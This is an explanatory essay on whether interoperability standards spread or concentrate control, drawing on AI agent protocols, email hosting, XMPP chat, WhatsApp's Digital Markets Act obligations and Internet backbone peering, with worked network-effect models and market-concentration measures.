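# Interoperability between AI systems and the concentration of control

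## Interoperability, centralization and how each is measured

Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to work together. A Gmail user can write to an Outlook user, for example, because both services follow common rules. In artificial intelligence, the systems that need connecting are models, the applications that run on them, and agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by acting through tools, websites or other agents. Two sets of common rules for agents have appeared since 2024. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks.

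A protocol is a set of written rules that two systems follow when they communicate. An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or actions from another. Separately built systems that share formats and rules of this kind have an interoperability layer between them.

Such a layer could keep control over AI spread among many parties or make it easier for a few to gather it, and there are decent reasons to expect either. Open rules let a newcomer connect to existing systems, but they also let a dominant firm connect to everything. They can also create a control point, a function that users of the system cannot avoid, such as a directory or an identity check.

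Centralization matters because a party that nobody can avoid can watch what others do, and can shape or block it. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, calls these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Such a party can also charge more than it could if it had to compete, and a flaw in its single codebase affects everyone at once. But some central functions are useful or unavoidable. The domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses, needs a single agreed source of truth. Card payments benefit from a few specialists who focus on security. A central body also gives the public a single party to oversee and hold accountable. Nottingham worries most about centralization that people do not broadly regard as necessary or beneficial, that is unaccountable, or that favours parties whom nobody can later displace.

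### What counts as centralization

Nottingham's document, RFC 9518, came out in December 2023 in the series where internet engineers publish their specifications. It gives its author's view, not a consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main body that writes internet standards. It defines centralization as a situation in which one entity, or a small group, can "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" the operation or use of a function exclusively. Under this definition, a company that sets prices for its own customers does not centralize a function so long as those customers can get it elsewhere, because the company's control is not exclusive.

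Concentrated control is different from a single point of failure, which is what engineers often mean by "centralized". A cloud company can spread its service over many buildings, so that no single cut cable or failed server stops it, and still decide alone who may use the service and at what price.

Nottingham argues that decentralized technical standards may be necessary to avoid centralization but are not sufficient. Standards bodies cannot control much of what drives centralization, including economies of scale, privileged access to data, and the law. Standards are also voluntary, so a company can adopt one and still refuse to connect with its competitors. Removing control from one part of a system often moves it to another, for instance to whoever governs the system or writes the software that everyone runs. The Web had open protocols from the start, but large sites still came to dominate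 social networking and online marketplaces. Cryptocurrencies spread their ledgers over many machines, but a few people or organizations often control the voting power, funds and code.

In the companion post *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?*, Nottingham (2023) recalls starting the work optimistic that standards could make a difference, then losing that optimism after looking into the markets and incentives. The argument relies on examples, which show that open standards can fail to prevent centralization. That is enough to support the thesis, but the examples don't show how often standards fail or which conditions make failure likely.

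### Horizontal and vertical interoperability

*Interoperability in Digital Markets* (Bourreau, Krämer and Buiten, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of interoperability that have quite different economic effects. Horizontal interoperability connects competing services of the same kind, while vertical interoperability connects a service with something it depends on or complements. In 2026 the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, gave an example of how each can be missing: a Signal user in Europe cannot message a WhatsApp contact (horizontal), and Samsung earbuds may lack some of the features that Apple's own earbuds have on an iPhone (vertical).

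Horizontal interoperability pools the users of rival services, so a small service can offer access to as many people as a large one. Vertical interoperability lets users mix and match components. In its weaker version, one platform opens itself to outside developers, usually on its own terms. In its stronger version, several platforms share an interface, so a developer can build once and serve them all. MCP is meant to provide the stronger version, since a tool that supports it can serve competing AI applications. A2A may connect either rivals or complements.

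Connections can also run mostly one way. Facebook once let people post to it from other social networks but did not let them post from Facebook to those networks, which may have brought Facebook more content and hurt its rivals.

Bourreau and colleagues favour vertical obligations on dominant firms in some circumstances but advise strongly against horizontal ones in digital markets. The project's supporters included Apple and Meta, which had an obvious interest in the matter, though the researchers state that the views are their own. The European Union's Digital Markets Act later imposed both kinds of obligation on the largest platforms.

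### The five levels of AI

Control over AI has several parts, and a firm can hold each to a different degree. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) divides the industry into hardware, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. That division suits a study of production. For interoperability, it helps to group chips with cloud computing, group user data with the applications that collect it, and add the two levels where systems connect most.

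| Level | What it supplies | How control can gather there |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Processors, and rented computing for training and running models | High fixed costs; software written for one maker's chips; fees for moving data out |
| Models | Trained systems that produce text, code or images | Cost of training; selective access to the best models |
| Agent protocols | Rules by which agents reach tools and one another | A shared registry; power to change the rules |
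| Applications with user data | Chatbots, coding assistants and business software, with their users' files and histories | Data and habits that are hard to move |
| Distribution platforms | Operating systems, browsers and messaging apps through which people reach applications | Default settings; refusal of access |

The technical literature supports both additions. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) treats protocols as a separate layer, with MCP connecting agents to tools and A2A connecting agents to each other. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) describes device makers, application platforms, cloud providers and model companies competing to be the entry point through which people use agents. Device makers prefer standards at the lower layers, in transport and identity, where they can keep control of performance and reliability,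 while application platforms and cloud providers push for standards at higher layers.

Control can spread at one level of the AI industry while it concentrates at another. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, counts the developers whose language model is the best available at some price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and the price of a given quality of model fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Among suppliers to these developers, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most models, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The contrast is large, though the comparison is rough because those two shares date from 2023.

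The levels also affect one another. Gambacorta and Shreeti report that large technology companies supplied 67% of the funding for generative AI startups in 2023, and that some of these deals required the startup to use the investor's cloud. Even when many companies compete to develop models, they can therefore end up paying a few cloud providers and giving up some of their freedom of action to them.

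### Network effects and the large firm's objection

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct for a telephone, since every new subscriber is another person to call. It is indirect for a computer, because more owners attract more software, which benefits every owner. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) is the standard analysis of how network effects influence a firm's willingness to connect its products with those of other firms.

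In the model, a buyer will pay up to a basic amount, which differs from person to person, plus v(y), the value of belonging to a network of expected size y. Here y is a single firm's expected sales if products are incompatible, and all firms' expected combined sales if they are compatible. A firm receives the price A + v(y) − z, where A is the highest basic amount any buyer would pay and z is total sales. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales and buyers' expectations as given, and in equilibrium those expectations prove correct. Production costs nothing, and each firm does best by selling a quantity equal to the price it receives, so its profit is its sales squared.

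Some illustrative numbers (not Katz and Shapiro's own) show the conflict. Suppose there are two firms, A is 10, v(y) is 30y/(y + 10), and compatibility costs nothing. If the products are incompatible and buyers expect only the first firm to survive, it sells about 13.7 units at a price of 13.7 and earns 187. The second firm, with no network to offer, could charge only 10 − 13.7, which is below zero, so it stays out and the buyers' expectation comes true. If the products are compatible, each firm sells 10 units at a price of 10 and earns 100. Buyers' benefit, net of what they pay, rises from 93 to 200. The firms' combined profit also rises, from 187 to 200, but the first firm's profit falls by 87.

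Katz and Shapiro find more generally that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society as a whole would gain from it. Firms with small networks tend to want it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. The outcome depends partly on whether a firm can achieve compatibility alone. If compatibility requires a joint standard, the large firm can veto it unless the small firm can pay it to agree (in the example, 87 out of a gain of 100 would be enough). If an adapter is enough, the small firm can build one itself, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. Patent and copyright law help determine which of these situations applies in a market.

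This is a one-period model in which products differ only in the size of their networks, and Katz and Shapiro declined to draw policy conclusions from it. Still, given the model, it is puzzling when a leading company gives a protocol away. Perhaps the company has no lead to protect at that level, expects market growth to make up for a smaller share, or plans to make its money at a different level.

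### Switching and using several services at once

Pooled networks help users only if users can change providers. A switching cost is the money, time, and data or function lost in making that change. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) describes several switching costs in AI: code tuned to particular hardware, staff who must learn new skills, long-term credits, and charges for transferring data. A common interface lowers some of these costs but not others, such as the credits.

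Users can also multi-home, which means using several competing services at the same time. In a 2021 survey cited by Bourreau and Krämer (2026) in *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services*, 73% of German messaging users did so. Bourreau and Krämer argue that horizontal interoperability can backfire when users multi-home. Once a dominant app and a small one connect, someone who uses both can delete the small app and still reach everyone on it, though with fewer features. If they do, the small app becomes less valuable to its remaining users and may lose some of them as well.

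Apple, Google and Amazon were among that paper's supporters, but Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, starts from a similar position. Its *Mandated interoperability in digital markets* accepts that a market may stay open to challengers without interoperability if people can easily use several services at once (multi-homing). The feedback loop is a theoretical result, and how much it matters will depend on how many people keep the second app only to reach its users and how many prefer the app itself.

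### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the usual measure of market concentration. It is the sum of firms' squared market shares, and it ranges from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 1, for a monopoly. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight. Four equal firms have an HHI of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, but four firms with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent have an HHI of 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, about the same as two equal firms.

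American authorities multiply the figure by 10,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), they generally regard a market above 1,800 points, or 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale, as highly concentrated. A market divided equally among five firms exceeds that threshold, but one divided equally among six does not.

The HHI is easy to compute, but people can easily read too much into it. It requires a defined market, which is awkward for a protocol that nobody sells. It covers one level at a time, so a company with a moderate share at all five levels of AI looks harmless at each. It also measures shares at a single point in time, so a leader with 70% of the market scores the same whether or not its customers could easily leave. Authorities at the OECD roundtable noted that conventional indicators may miss competitive dynamics in fast-moving markets.

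The largest gap in market-share measures is that they miss control by someone who holds no market share. Hundreds of companies could sell equal numbers of domain names, giving an HHI close to zero, while a single organisation, ICANN, oversees the name system they all depend on. ICANN includes governments, network operators and users in its decisions, which limits the danger, but market shares would reveal neither its power nor the limits on it. Finding such control requires asking who runs the directory, who can refuse a connection and who can change the rules.

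### How a standard can spread control or gather it

A standard can spread control in two main ways. Newcomers can enter more cheaply because they can use connections that others have already built, and customers can switch suppliers more easily because they don't have to rebuild everything around the one they replace.

The same standard can concentrate control in four ways. First, easy switching lets buyers leave a leading product, but it also lets them all move to one that is clearly better or cheaper. Second, a function that everyone supplies in the same form earns little, so profit can shift to something scarce that is used alongside it. Nottingham mentions this shift as a reason companies tolerate open standards. Third, a standard can require a shared control point. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) found that four of the nine agent protocols it examined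 rely on a centralized registry. Fourth, whoever controls the specification can shape it to their advantage, either by deciding on changes or by adding proprietary extensions that others must then support. Large vendors added such extensions to SOAP, an earlier format for messages between programs that was of little use without them.

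## Email and chat: open standards for sending messages

Email and chat do much the same job, and engineers have written open standards for both. Competing mail services use the email standard to exchange messages. The largest chat services either never connected to one another or later disconnected. European law now requires WhatsApp to open to outside apps.

### How an email travels

Suppose Ana, at ana@clinic.example, writes to ben@school.example, and the clinic and the school each run a mail server. The servers exchange mail using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. Ana's mail program logs in to the clinic's server with a password and sends it the message. The clinic's server looks up the part of Ben's address after the @ sign in the domain name system, where the school has published a mail exchanger (MX) record identifying the machine that accepts its mail.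 The clinic's server connects to that machine, and the two servers exchange names. The school's server lists the optional features it supports, such as encrypting the connection, and the clinic's server gives the sender's and recipient's addresses. If the school's server accepts them, the clinic's server sends the text of the message, and the school's server puts the message in Ben's mailbox.

Users need a password to send email through their provider, but the provider's server can deliver it to another server without one. A mail server has to accept connections from servers it doesn't know, because otherwise nobody could write to a new correspondent. Anyone with a domain name, a stable internet connection and free software such as Postfix can therefore run one, without a licence or a contract with Google or Microsoft.

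### How spam helped the large hosts

Strangers can also send junk. Receiving servers therefore filter messages by their contents and by the sender's reputation, which is a record of how much mail the sender's domain and network address have sent and how often recipients marked it as spam. A new server has no record. Receiving servers also check that a message really comes from the domain it names. Domain owners make this possible by publishing a list of permitted sending servers (SPF) and adding a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). Neither costs much, but somebody at the clinic has to maintain both and find out what went wrong when a large host starts refusing the clinic's mail.

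Twilio, which sends bulk email for other companies, warns that each large mailbox provider has its own proprietary algorithms and that providers often reach different conclusions about the same sender. Nottingham points out that large hosts have much more power than small ones. When a large host decides that a small host's mail is unwanted, the small host can barely function and has little recourse. The small host can't credibly threaten to do the same, because refusing mail from Gmail would mostly hurt its own users.

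In 2024 Google and Yahoo set formal conditions for bulk senders. Anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses must use SPF and DKIM, publish a policy for mail that fails the checks, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. These rules are sensible, but they go beyond what SMTP requires. Bulk senders had to comply because so many recipients use the two services.

An organization can avoid most of this work by paying a specialist to run its mail and pointing its MX record at the specialist's servers. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) measured how many organizations did so, using snapshots from June 2017 to June 2021. The study covered 93,538 domains that stayed on Alexa's list of the million most popular websites throughout, 580,537 random .com domains, and 3,496 .gov domains, which belong to American government bodies and were tracked from June 2018.

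An MX record doesn't always show who runs a domain's mail server. One company's record named a machine under the company's own domain, but the machine that answered was Google's. So the researchers looked first at each server's security certificate, then at the name in its greeting, and only then at the MX record, and they checked doubtful cases by hand. In a test on 1,200 domains, this method missed 21. The MX record alone correctly identified the provider for only 40% of one sample of .com domains.

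Among the popular domains, the large hosts gained and self-hosting shrank:

| Who received the mail | June 2017 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Microsoft | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Top five companies together | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| The domain's own server | 11.7% | 7.9% |

More than a quarter of the domains that gave up their own mail servers moved to Google or Microsoft, according to *Who's got your mail?*, a summary by the researchers' university, UC San Diego. Among the random .com domains, which mostly belong to small sites, the web host GoDaddy had the largest share, but its share was shrinking while Google's and Microsoft's grew.

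The 2021 shares of the popular domains imply an HHI of about 0.1, well below the American threshold of 0.18 for high concentration. That probably understates the concentration of email, because the calculation counts each domain once, regardless of how many mailboxes it has. Gmail had an estimated 1.5 billion users at the time, but gmail.com would have counted as a single domain.

The method also identifies only the first machine to receive the mail. Many organizations have a filtering company inspect their mail before it reaches the host that stores it. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that 13% of the 1,000 most popular domains in the 2021 data used one of two such companies. Google or Microsoft may well store the mail of some of these domains. Zoom, for instance, appears to receive its mail through the filtering company Proofpoint and store it with Google.

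That inference about Zoom comes from *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026), a newer study of a different kind of dependence. It examined which mail systems support hybrid encryption, which combines current methods with ones designed to withstand quantum computers. Google's receiving servers supported it, while Microsoft, Zoho and Yandex showed no support in any snapshot. Customers of those three have to wait for their host to add it. Organizations that run their own systems can add it sooner, and some did. Of 52,596 domains that host their own webmail, 3,261 gained support in two weeks of late summer and 72 lost it.

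### What the email standard still protects

A customer of the smallest mail host can exchange email with any Gmail user. A small host can therefore survive on a small share of the market, because its customers don't need a second account at Gmail and don't need to persuade anyone else to join.

An organization with its own domain can also change its email host. It copies its stored mail to a new provider and updates its MX record, and other people's servers send mail to the new provider the next time they look up that record. Ana would keep writing to ben@school.example without knowing that the school had moved from Microsoft to a local company. Someone whose address ends in gmail.com can't take it to another provider, because Google owns that domain. They can open an account elsewhere, but they have to tell everybody their new address.

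Open standards let all the domains in the Liu study move their mail in this way. Many did, and on balance they moved toward the largest hosts, Google and Microsoft, presumably because those hosts were cheaper or better. Neither company has exclusive control of email as a result, but both have influence over anyone who wants to reach their users, and that influence grows with each customer.

### XMPP and Google Talk

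Chat gained a similar standard in 2004, when the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP), which began as an open-source project called Jabber, became an internet standard. Its addresses look like email addresses. When a user of one server writes to a user of another, the first server looks up the second in the domain name system, connects to it, and sends the message once the servers have checked each other's identity. Servers also pass on presence, meaning whether a contact is online. Any operator can run a server, and servers that agree to connect form a federation.

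Google adopted XMPP for Google Talk, the chat service it launched in 2005, and opened the service to federation in January 2006, so its users could chat with people on servers run by universities or hobbyists. In May 2013 Google introduced a replacement, Hangouts, that did not federate. People who moved to Hangouts could no longer use it to chat with contacts on outside servers. Google phased out Google Talk over the following years and ended the last support for it in 2022.

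Katz and Shapiro's model fits this history well. In 2006 Google was a newcomer facing AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo, so a shared network was worth more to it than its own. By 2013 it had hundreds of millions of users through Gmail and Android, and connecting to the independent XMPP servers let them reach few additional people. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, also complained that month that Microsoft had connected its users to Google's chat without opening its own service in return.

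Google also had technical reasons. It wanted group video and conversations that synced across a person's phone and computer, which XMPP handled poorly at the time. A single company can change its servers and app in the same week, but Nottingham observes that such features come more slowly to a decentralized system because many independent operators have to coordinate.

Other large operators used XMPP without federation. Facebook let XMPP programs connect to its chat service from 2010 to 2015 but never linked its servers to anyone else's. WhatsApp built its early system on a modified version of XMPP and kept the service closed. The standard described how two servers could exchange messages, but nothing obliged a company to accept connections from other operators' servers. Nottingham concludes that some operators deliberately kept their users from communicating with people on other services.

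Email also runs on a voluntary standard, but Google has not cut Gmail off from other hosts, probably because email already linked thousands of organizations when Gmail arrived in 2004. Most of the people a Gmail user wanted to reach used other hosts, so a closed Gmail would have been of little use. Chat developed inside closed services, and no large operator ever depended as much on contacts reached through XMPP.

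### The condition on AOL

American regulators had tried to open up chat before Google Talk existed. In 1999 Microsoft launched MSN Messenger, which let its users message people on AOL Instant Messenger (AIM), and AOL repeatedly blocked this feature. Two years later AOL, then the largest internet provider in the United States, needed approval to merge with Time Warner, which owned cable networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) worried about AOL's directory of user names and who was online, which no competitor could reproduce.

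The FCC approved the merger of AOL and Time Warner in January 2001, but barred the merged company from offering advanced instant messaging, such as video chat, over Time Warner's cable lines until it met an interoperability requirement. The company could meet the requirement by adopting a recognized industry standard, or by signing an interoperability contract with one significant competitor before the launch and with two more within 180 days. It could also ask the FCC to drop the condition by showing that circumstances had changed.

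AOL chose the last of these options. Microsoft and Yahoo had gained users in the meantime, and the FCC lifted the condition in August 2003. AOL had not opened AIM to either company while the condition was in force.

The design of the condition explains most of this. It applied to a video product that few people yet wanted, and not to AIM's text messaging, where AOL was strong. AOL could comply by waiting, which did it little harm. The episode is therefore a weak test of whether compulsory interoperability works, because nobody was ever compelled to interoperate. AIM lost its lead anyway as people installed several chat programs side by side and later moved to apps on their phones, and it closed in 2017.

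### What the Digital Markets Act requires of WhatsApp

Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires a gatekeeper to make the basic functions of its existing messaging service interoperable with another provider's service, free of charge, when that provider asks. The gatekeeper must publish its technical and contractual terms in a reference offer and preserve the level of security its own users have, including end-to-end encryption. It may exchange only the personal data strictly necessary for the connection. Users of both services can choose whether to take part.

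The interoperability duty binds Meta, for WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, but lets smaller services stay closed. The European Commission decided in 2024 not to designate Apple's iMessage. Its *Commission Decision of 25.3.2024* (2024) gave Meta extra time for Messenger, which Meta (2025) reports has been open to requests since November 2024. The Commission is pursuing the dispute over AI chatbots' access to WhatsApp separately, under competition law.

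The functions come in stages, counted from the Commission's designation of Meta in September 2023:

| Function | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text and files between two people | March 2024 | In use since November 2025 |
| Text and files in groups | September 2025 | First outside app connected in December 2026 |
| Voice and video calls | September 2027 | Not available |

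Encryption makes the connection harder to build than one between mail servers. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation can read the messages, and the servers in between carry scrambled text. Before an outside app can write to a WhatsApp user, it needs that person's public keys, which WhatsApp's server supplies. The app combines them with private keys on the sender's phone to compute a secret that the recipient's phone can also compute but the server cannot. The app uses this secret to scramble the message and sends it to WhatsApp's server, which delivers it to the recipient's phone, where it is unscrambled.

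According to PPC Land (2026), an outside app can connect to WhatsApp's servers either directly, bypassing its own company's servers, or through a proxy server. Either way, WhatsApp's servers deliver the message, so WhatsApp learns which accounts are communicating and when, but not what they write.

Unlike email, this arrangement requires each outside company to sign an agreement with Meta and complete its onboarding process. The clinic in the earlier example needed nobody's approval to write to the school. Connecting to WhatsApp also doesn't connect outside apps to each other, so Meta is the hub and has a point of control that doesn't exist in SMTP. The law limits how Meta can use that control by requiring free access and allowing only justified security measures.

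### Which apps have connected

In March 2024, WhatsApp began accepting requests from outside apps to connect, but the first apps, BirdyChat (a Latvian app for work conversations) and Haiket, did not connect until November 2025. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) says the work took more than three years and users who opt in can exchange text, images, voice messages, videos and files.

BirdyChat opened to the public in May 2026 and is now called Balsio. Haiket was still in advanced beta testing when Meta (2026) filed its compliance summary in March. A reviewer who tried to download it in June could only join a waiting list.

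Group chats followed on December 4, 2026, with Balsio as the only partner. Meta had declared its side of the feature ready by March, more than half a year before anybody could use it. Stan (2026) notes in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* that Meta has named only two partners since the obligations took effect, neither a major rival.

Groups that mix WhatsApp and Balsio users can have at most 20 people, according to GeekRadar's *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here’s what members share* (2026). WhatsApp users can send voice notes to Balsio users but cannot receive any from them, and Balsio's desktop and web apps don't support chats with WhatsApp. Members of a mixed group can see one another's WhatsApp phone numbers and Balsio email addresses, even if they have never been in contact. Both people in a conversation must be in the European Economic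 Area, as BirdyChat explained when it announced the connection.

The opt-in setting probably matters more than any of these. A WhatsApp user has to find the setting for third-party chats, switch it on and select Balsio before a Balsio user can reach them. Article 7 lets users decide whether to take part, but it does not require the setting to be off by default. A new service can therefore promise its customers only that they may reach the small group of WhatsApp users who have found the setting and turned it on.

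There is little data on uptake. BirdyChat had a waiting list of 50,000 people when it opened, and it says that about 40 million European WhatsApp users would see a banner about it in their settings. Those numbers measure interest and advertising reach, not how many people exchange messages between the two apps. For comparison, 93% of Germans use WhatsApp, according to the German network regulator.

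In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed among the benefits of the DMA new messaging apps that had launched "thanks to interoperability obligations". This is a fair description of BirdyChat, whose main attraction is its link to WhatsApp. But an app with €1.7 million in funding and a waiting list puts little pressure on Meta.

Larger competitors have not connected to WhatsApp. *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing* (Lee, 2026) reports that the encrypted messengers Signal and Threema have ruled it out because of privacy concerns, and that there is no sign of a connection from Apple's iMessage or Google Messages.

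### Could a connection help WhatsApp?

Bourreau and Krämer's argument about multi-homing suggests that successfully connecting Meta's messaging apps with smaller ones could leave Meta stronger. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, everyone has the large app and 30 also have a small one. Ten of the 30 prefer the small app, but the other 20 keep it only to reach friends who insist on using it. If the two apps were connected, those 20 could drop the small one.

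Now the law connects the two apps. Those 20 people can reach their friends from the large app, so they delete the small one, which shrinks from 30 users to 10. Any feature that works only between users of the small app now works for 45 pairs of people instead of 435. This makes the app less attractive to the people who liked it best, and newcomers see a service in decline. Before the connection, the small app was on 30 phones and might have grown from there.

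Supporters of a mandate can use the same town to respond. Before the connection, nobody could give up the large app without losing touch with most of their neighbours. Afterwards, the 10 people who prefer the small app can delete the large one. Some of the 70 people who had only the large app may also have preferred the small one but not wanted to run two apps, and they can now switch. If more than 20 do, the small app ends up with more users than it had before the connection. The 20 who left the small app already had the large one, so the large app gains more of their time but no new users.

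Lee makes the same point from a user's side. In Lee's view, such a connection is meant to let a person delete WhatsApp and still write to people who use it. Lee could not do that because of the opt-in setting, and counted five messaging apps on one phone.

So the disagreement is partly about whether more people stay with the large app only because everyone else uses it, or keep a small one only to reach its users. Many people in Germany use several messaging apps, so the second group could be large. But someone who uses Signal for its privacy will keep it even when WhatsApp can reach Signal users.

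Signal and Threema already have users, many of whom presumably also use WhatsApp, and have declined to connect with it, while BirdyChat and Haiket had almost no users to lose and accepted. This suggests that established small apps may stand to lose from connecting. But Signal and Threema say they declined because of privacy, which is plausible because they market themselves on it, and the pattern would be the same if that were their real reason.

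AOL's history gives Bourreau and Krämer better support. AIM had not connected to its main competitors when it lost its lead to services that people could install alongside it. Multi-homing, or using several services at once, was enough to unseat AIM, but WhatsApp's position in Germany shows that it did not keep a later leader from becoming as large.

Email shows that a market connected by open standards can keep many suppliers. The connection between hosts is always on and covers everything people ordinarily do with email, so a customer can move to a small host without also keeping a Gmail account. Thousands of hosts remain in business after decades of competition with much larger ones, and the large hosts gained share for reasons that had little to do with whom their customers could reach. But email was open before it had very large hosts, so it does not show that connecting an already concentrated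 market would produce many suppliers.

For WhatsApp, the record so far supports Bourreau and Krämer's doubt that a mandate would help competitors, but for a different reason. No established small app has connected, so none can have lost users in the way they describe. The mandate has achieved little because almost everyone who wants to use the connection must first persuade the other person to change a setting.

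## TCP/IP and the Internet backbone

Email and chat messages cross the Internet in packets, small blocks of data that each carry the address of the machine they are meant for. The Internet Protocol (IP) defines the packet and its address. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the receiving machine puts the data back in order and the sending machine resends whatever went missing. Every network on the Internet uses this pair of protocols, known as TCP/IP, but the networks' owners still have to agree to connect. By 1998 American and European regulators feared that one company could gain control of the main connections while fully complying with TCP/IP.

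### How TCP/IP beat its official rival

TCP/IP came out of the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Department of Defense, and became that network's only protocol on January 1, 1983. Its main rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards that national delegations negotiated in international bodies. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), OSI had the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations, and manufacturers including IBM and DEC. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States opposed the Internet as a non-standard American technology.

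OSI still lost to TCP/IP. Its committees wanted to finish a complete specification before anybody built it, and they had to reconcile so many interests that the result was very complicated and manufacturers struggled to make compatible products from it. The engineers behind TCP/IP expected working software with each proposal and revised their specifications as people used them. Bucknall and colleagues note that by the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their own work by email sent over TCP/IP. The Web then brought in many new users, and American and European authorities let their OSI requirements lapse.

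Official backing could not make up for a network's lack of users. TCP/IP also had an advantage because the American government had paid for it and let anyone use it, so a company could adopt it without depending on a competitor.

### Peering and transit

Until April 1995 the US National Science Foundation funded the Internet's backbone, the long-distance network that joined the regional ones. Private companies then took over, each with its own backbone. They connected their networks at exchange points, buildings where many operators installed equipment. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 8 July 1998* (1998), operators at most of these points had no duty to connect with one another.

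Operators that did connect usually chose between peering and transit. In peering, two networks exchange traffic without payment, but each accepts only traffic for its own customers, including smaller networks that buy from it. In transit, one network pays another to carry its traffic to and from the whole Internet. If network A peers with B, and B peers with C, A can't use B to reach C, because B would be carrying traffic between two networks that pay it nothing. A has to peer with C as well, or buy transit.

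A few large networks peered with one another so completely that they could reach every address without paying anyone. All other networks bought transit from them, directly or through a reseller. The European Commission counted 16 of these top-level networks in 1998, using a generous definition.

Size largely determined which networks could peer. When a small network connected to a large one, its customers gained access to thousands of sites, while the large network's customers gained a few dozen or a few hundred. The large network could therefore refuse to peer and offer paid transit instead. In 1997 UUNET, a WorldCom subsidiary with one of the largest backbones, tried to end free peering with a number of smaller networks. The attempt met a hostile public reaction and failed.

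A large network could also hurt a smaller one more quietly, by no longer enlarging the link between them. Traffic was growing so fast that the link would soon delay and lose packets. Both networks' customers would notice, but the smaller network would suffer more because a larger share of its traffic crossed the link.

### When a large network gains from a bad connection

In *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* (1999; journal version 2000), Crémer, Rey and Tirole worked out when such neglect would be profitable. Their model extends Katz and Shapiro's to firms that start with different numbers of customers.

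Two networks, i and j, have existing customers bᵢ and bⱼ, who cannot leave because of their contracts. They compete for new customers, qᵢ and qⱼ. The quality of the link between them, t, runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (as good as being on the same network). Each reachable user adds v to what a customer will pay. Network i can then charge new customers a price of

pᵢ = 1 + v(bᵢ + t·bⱼ) − (1 − v)qᵢ − (1 − t·v)qⱼ

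The 1 is the most any new customer would pay just to be online. The next term is the value of reaching both networks' existing customers, with those on the other network discounted by t. The last two terms lower the price as the networks sign up more people, because the additional people care less about being online. New customers also make the service more valuable to one another, so the price falls less than it otherwise would.

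Each network takes the other's number of new customers as given and chooses its own to maximize its profit, (pᵢ − c)qᵢ, where c is the cost of connecting one more customer. The resulting profit is (1 − v)qᵢ². Both networks have to maintain the link between them, so the less willing one determines its quality.

For illustration (the numbers are not from the paper), suppose v is 0.3 and c is 0.5. The large network has 0.6 existing customers for every potential new one, and the small network has 0.2. With a perfect link, a newcomer can reach all 0.8 existing customers from either network. Each network's best choice of q, its number of new customers, satisfies 1.4q = 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7q, so each signs up 0.352 new customers and earns 0.087. The table compares this with what happens if the large network cuts the link, and with two networks of equal size.

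| Existing customers | Link | New customers of each network | Profit of each network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | Perfect | 0.352 and 0.352 | 0.087 and 0.087 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | None | 0.408 and 0.108 | 0.117 and 0.008 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | Perfect | 0.352 and 0.352 | 0.087 and 0.087 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | None | 0.258 and 0.258 | 0.047 and 0.047 |

While the link is perfect, the large network's existing customers give it no advantage in attracting new ones. Cutting the link makes both services worse, and the total number of people who sign up falls from 0.705 to 0.517. But those who sign up now have a reason to prefer the large network, which gains more from this preference than it loses from the smaller market. If the networks are equal, neither has this advantage, so cutting the link hurts both.

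With these values of v and c, and 0.8 existing customers in total, the large network profits from cutting the link once its lead exceeds about 0.25, or when it has roughly two-thirds of the existing customers. A smaller lead is enough if people place more value on reaching one another.

The link may survive even then. Losing it costs the small network 0.079 and earns the large one only 0.030, so the small network could pay the large one an amount in between to keep it. This deal is plausible if the two can write a contract on the link's quality and check that both comply. Customers would stay connected, but the small network would be paying a competitor for a link that used to be free.

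When there are more than two networks, a leader can target its rivals one at a time. Crémer and colleagues begin with four equal networks, none of which wants to degrade a link, and then merge two of them, giving the merged company half of the existing customers. It would lose by cutting off both remaining rivals, because they would still be connected to each other and together have as many existing customers as it does. But it can gain by cutting off one. If v is 0.4, c is 0.5, and there is one existing customer for every potential new one, the merged company's profit rises from 0.084 to 0.091, and the disconnected rival signs up nobody. The other small network gains the most, with its profit rising from 0.084 to 0.185, so it has little reason to relay the disconnected rival's traffic.

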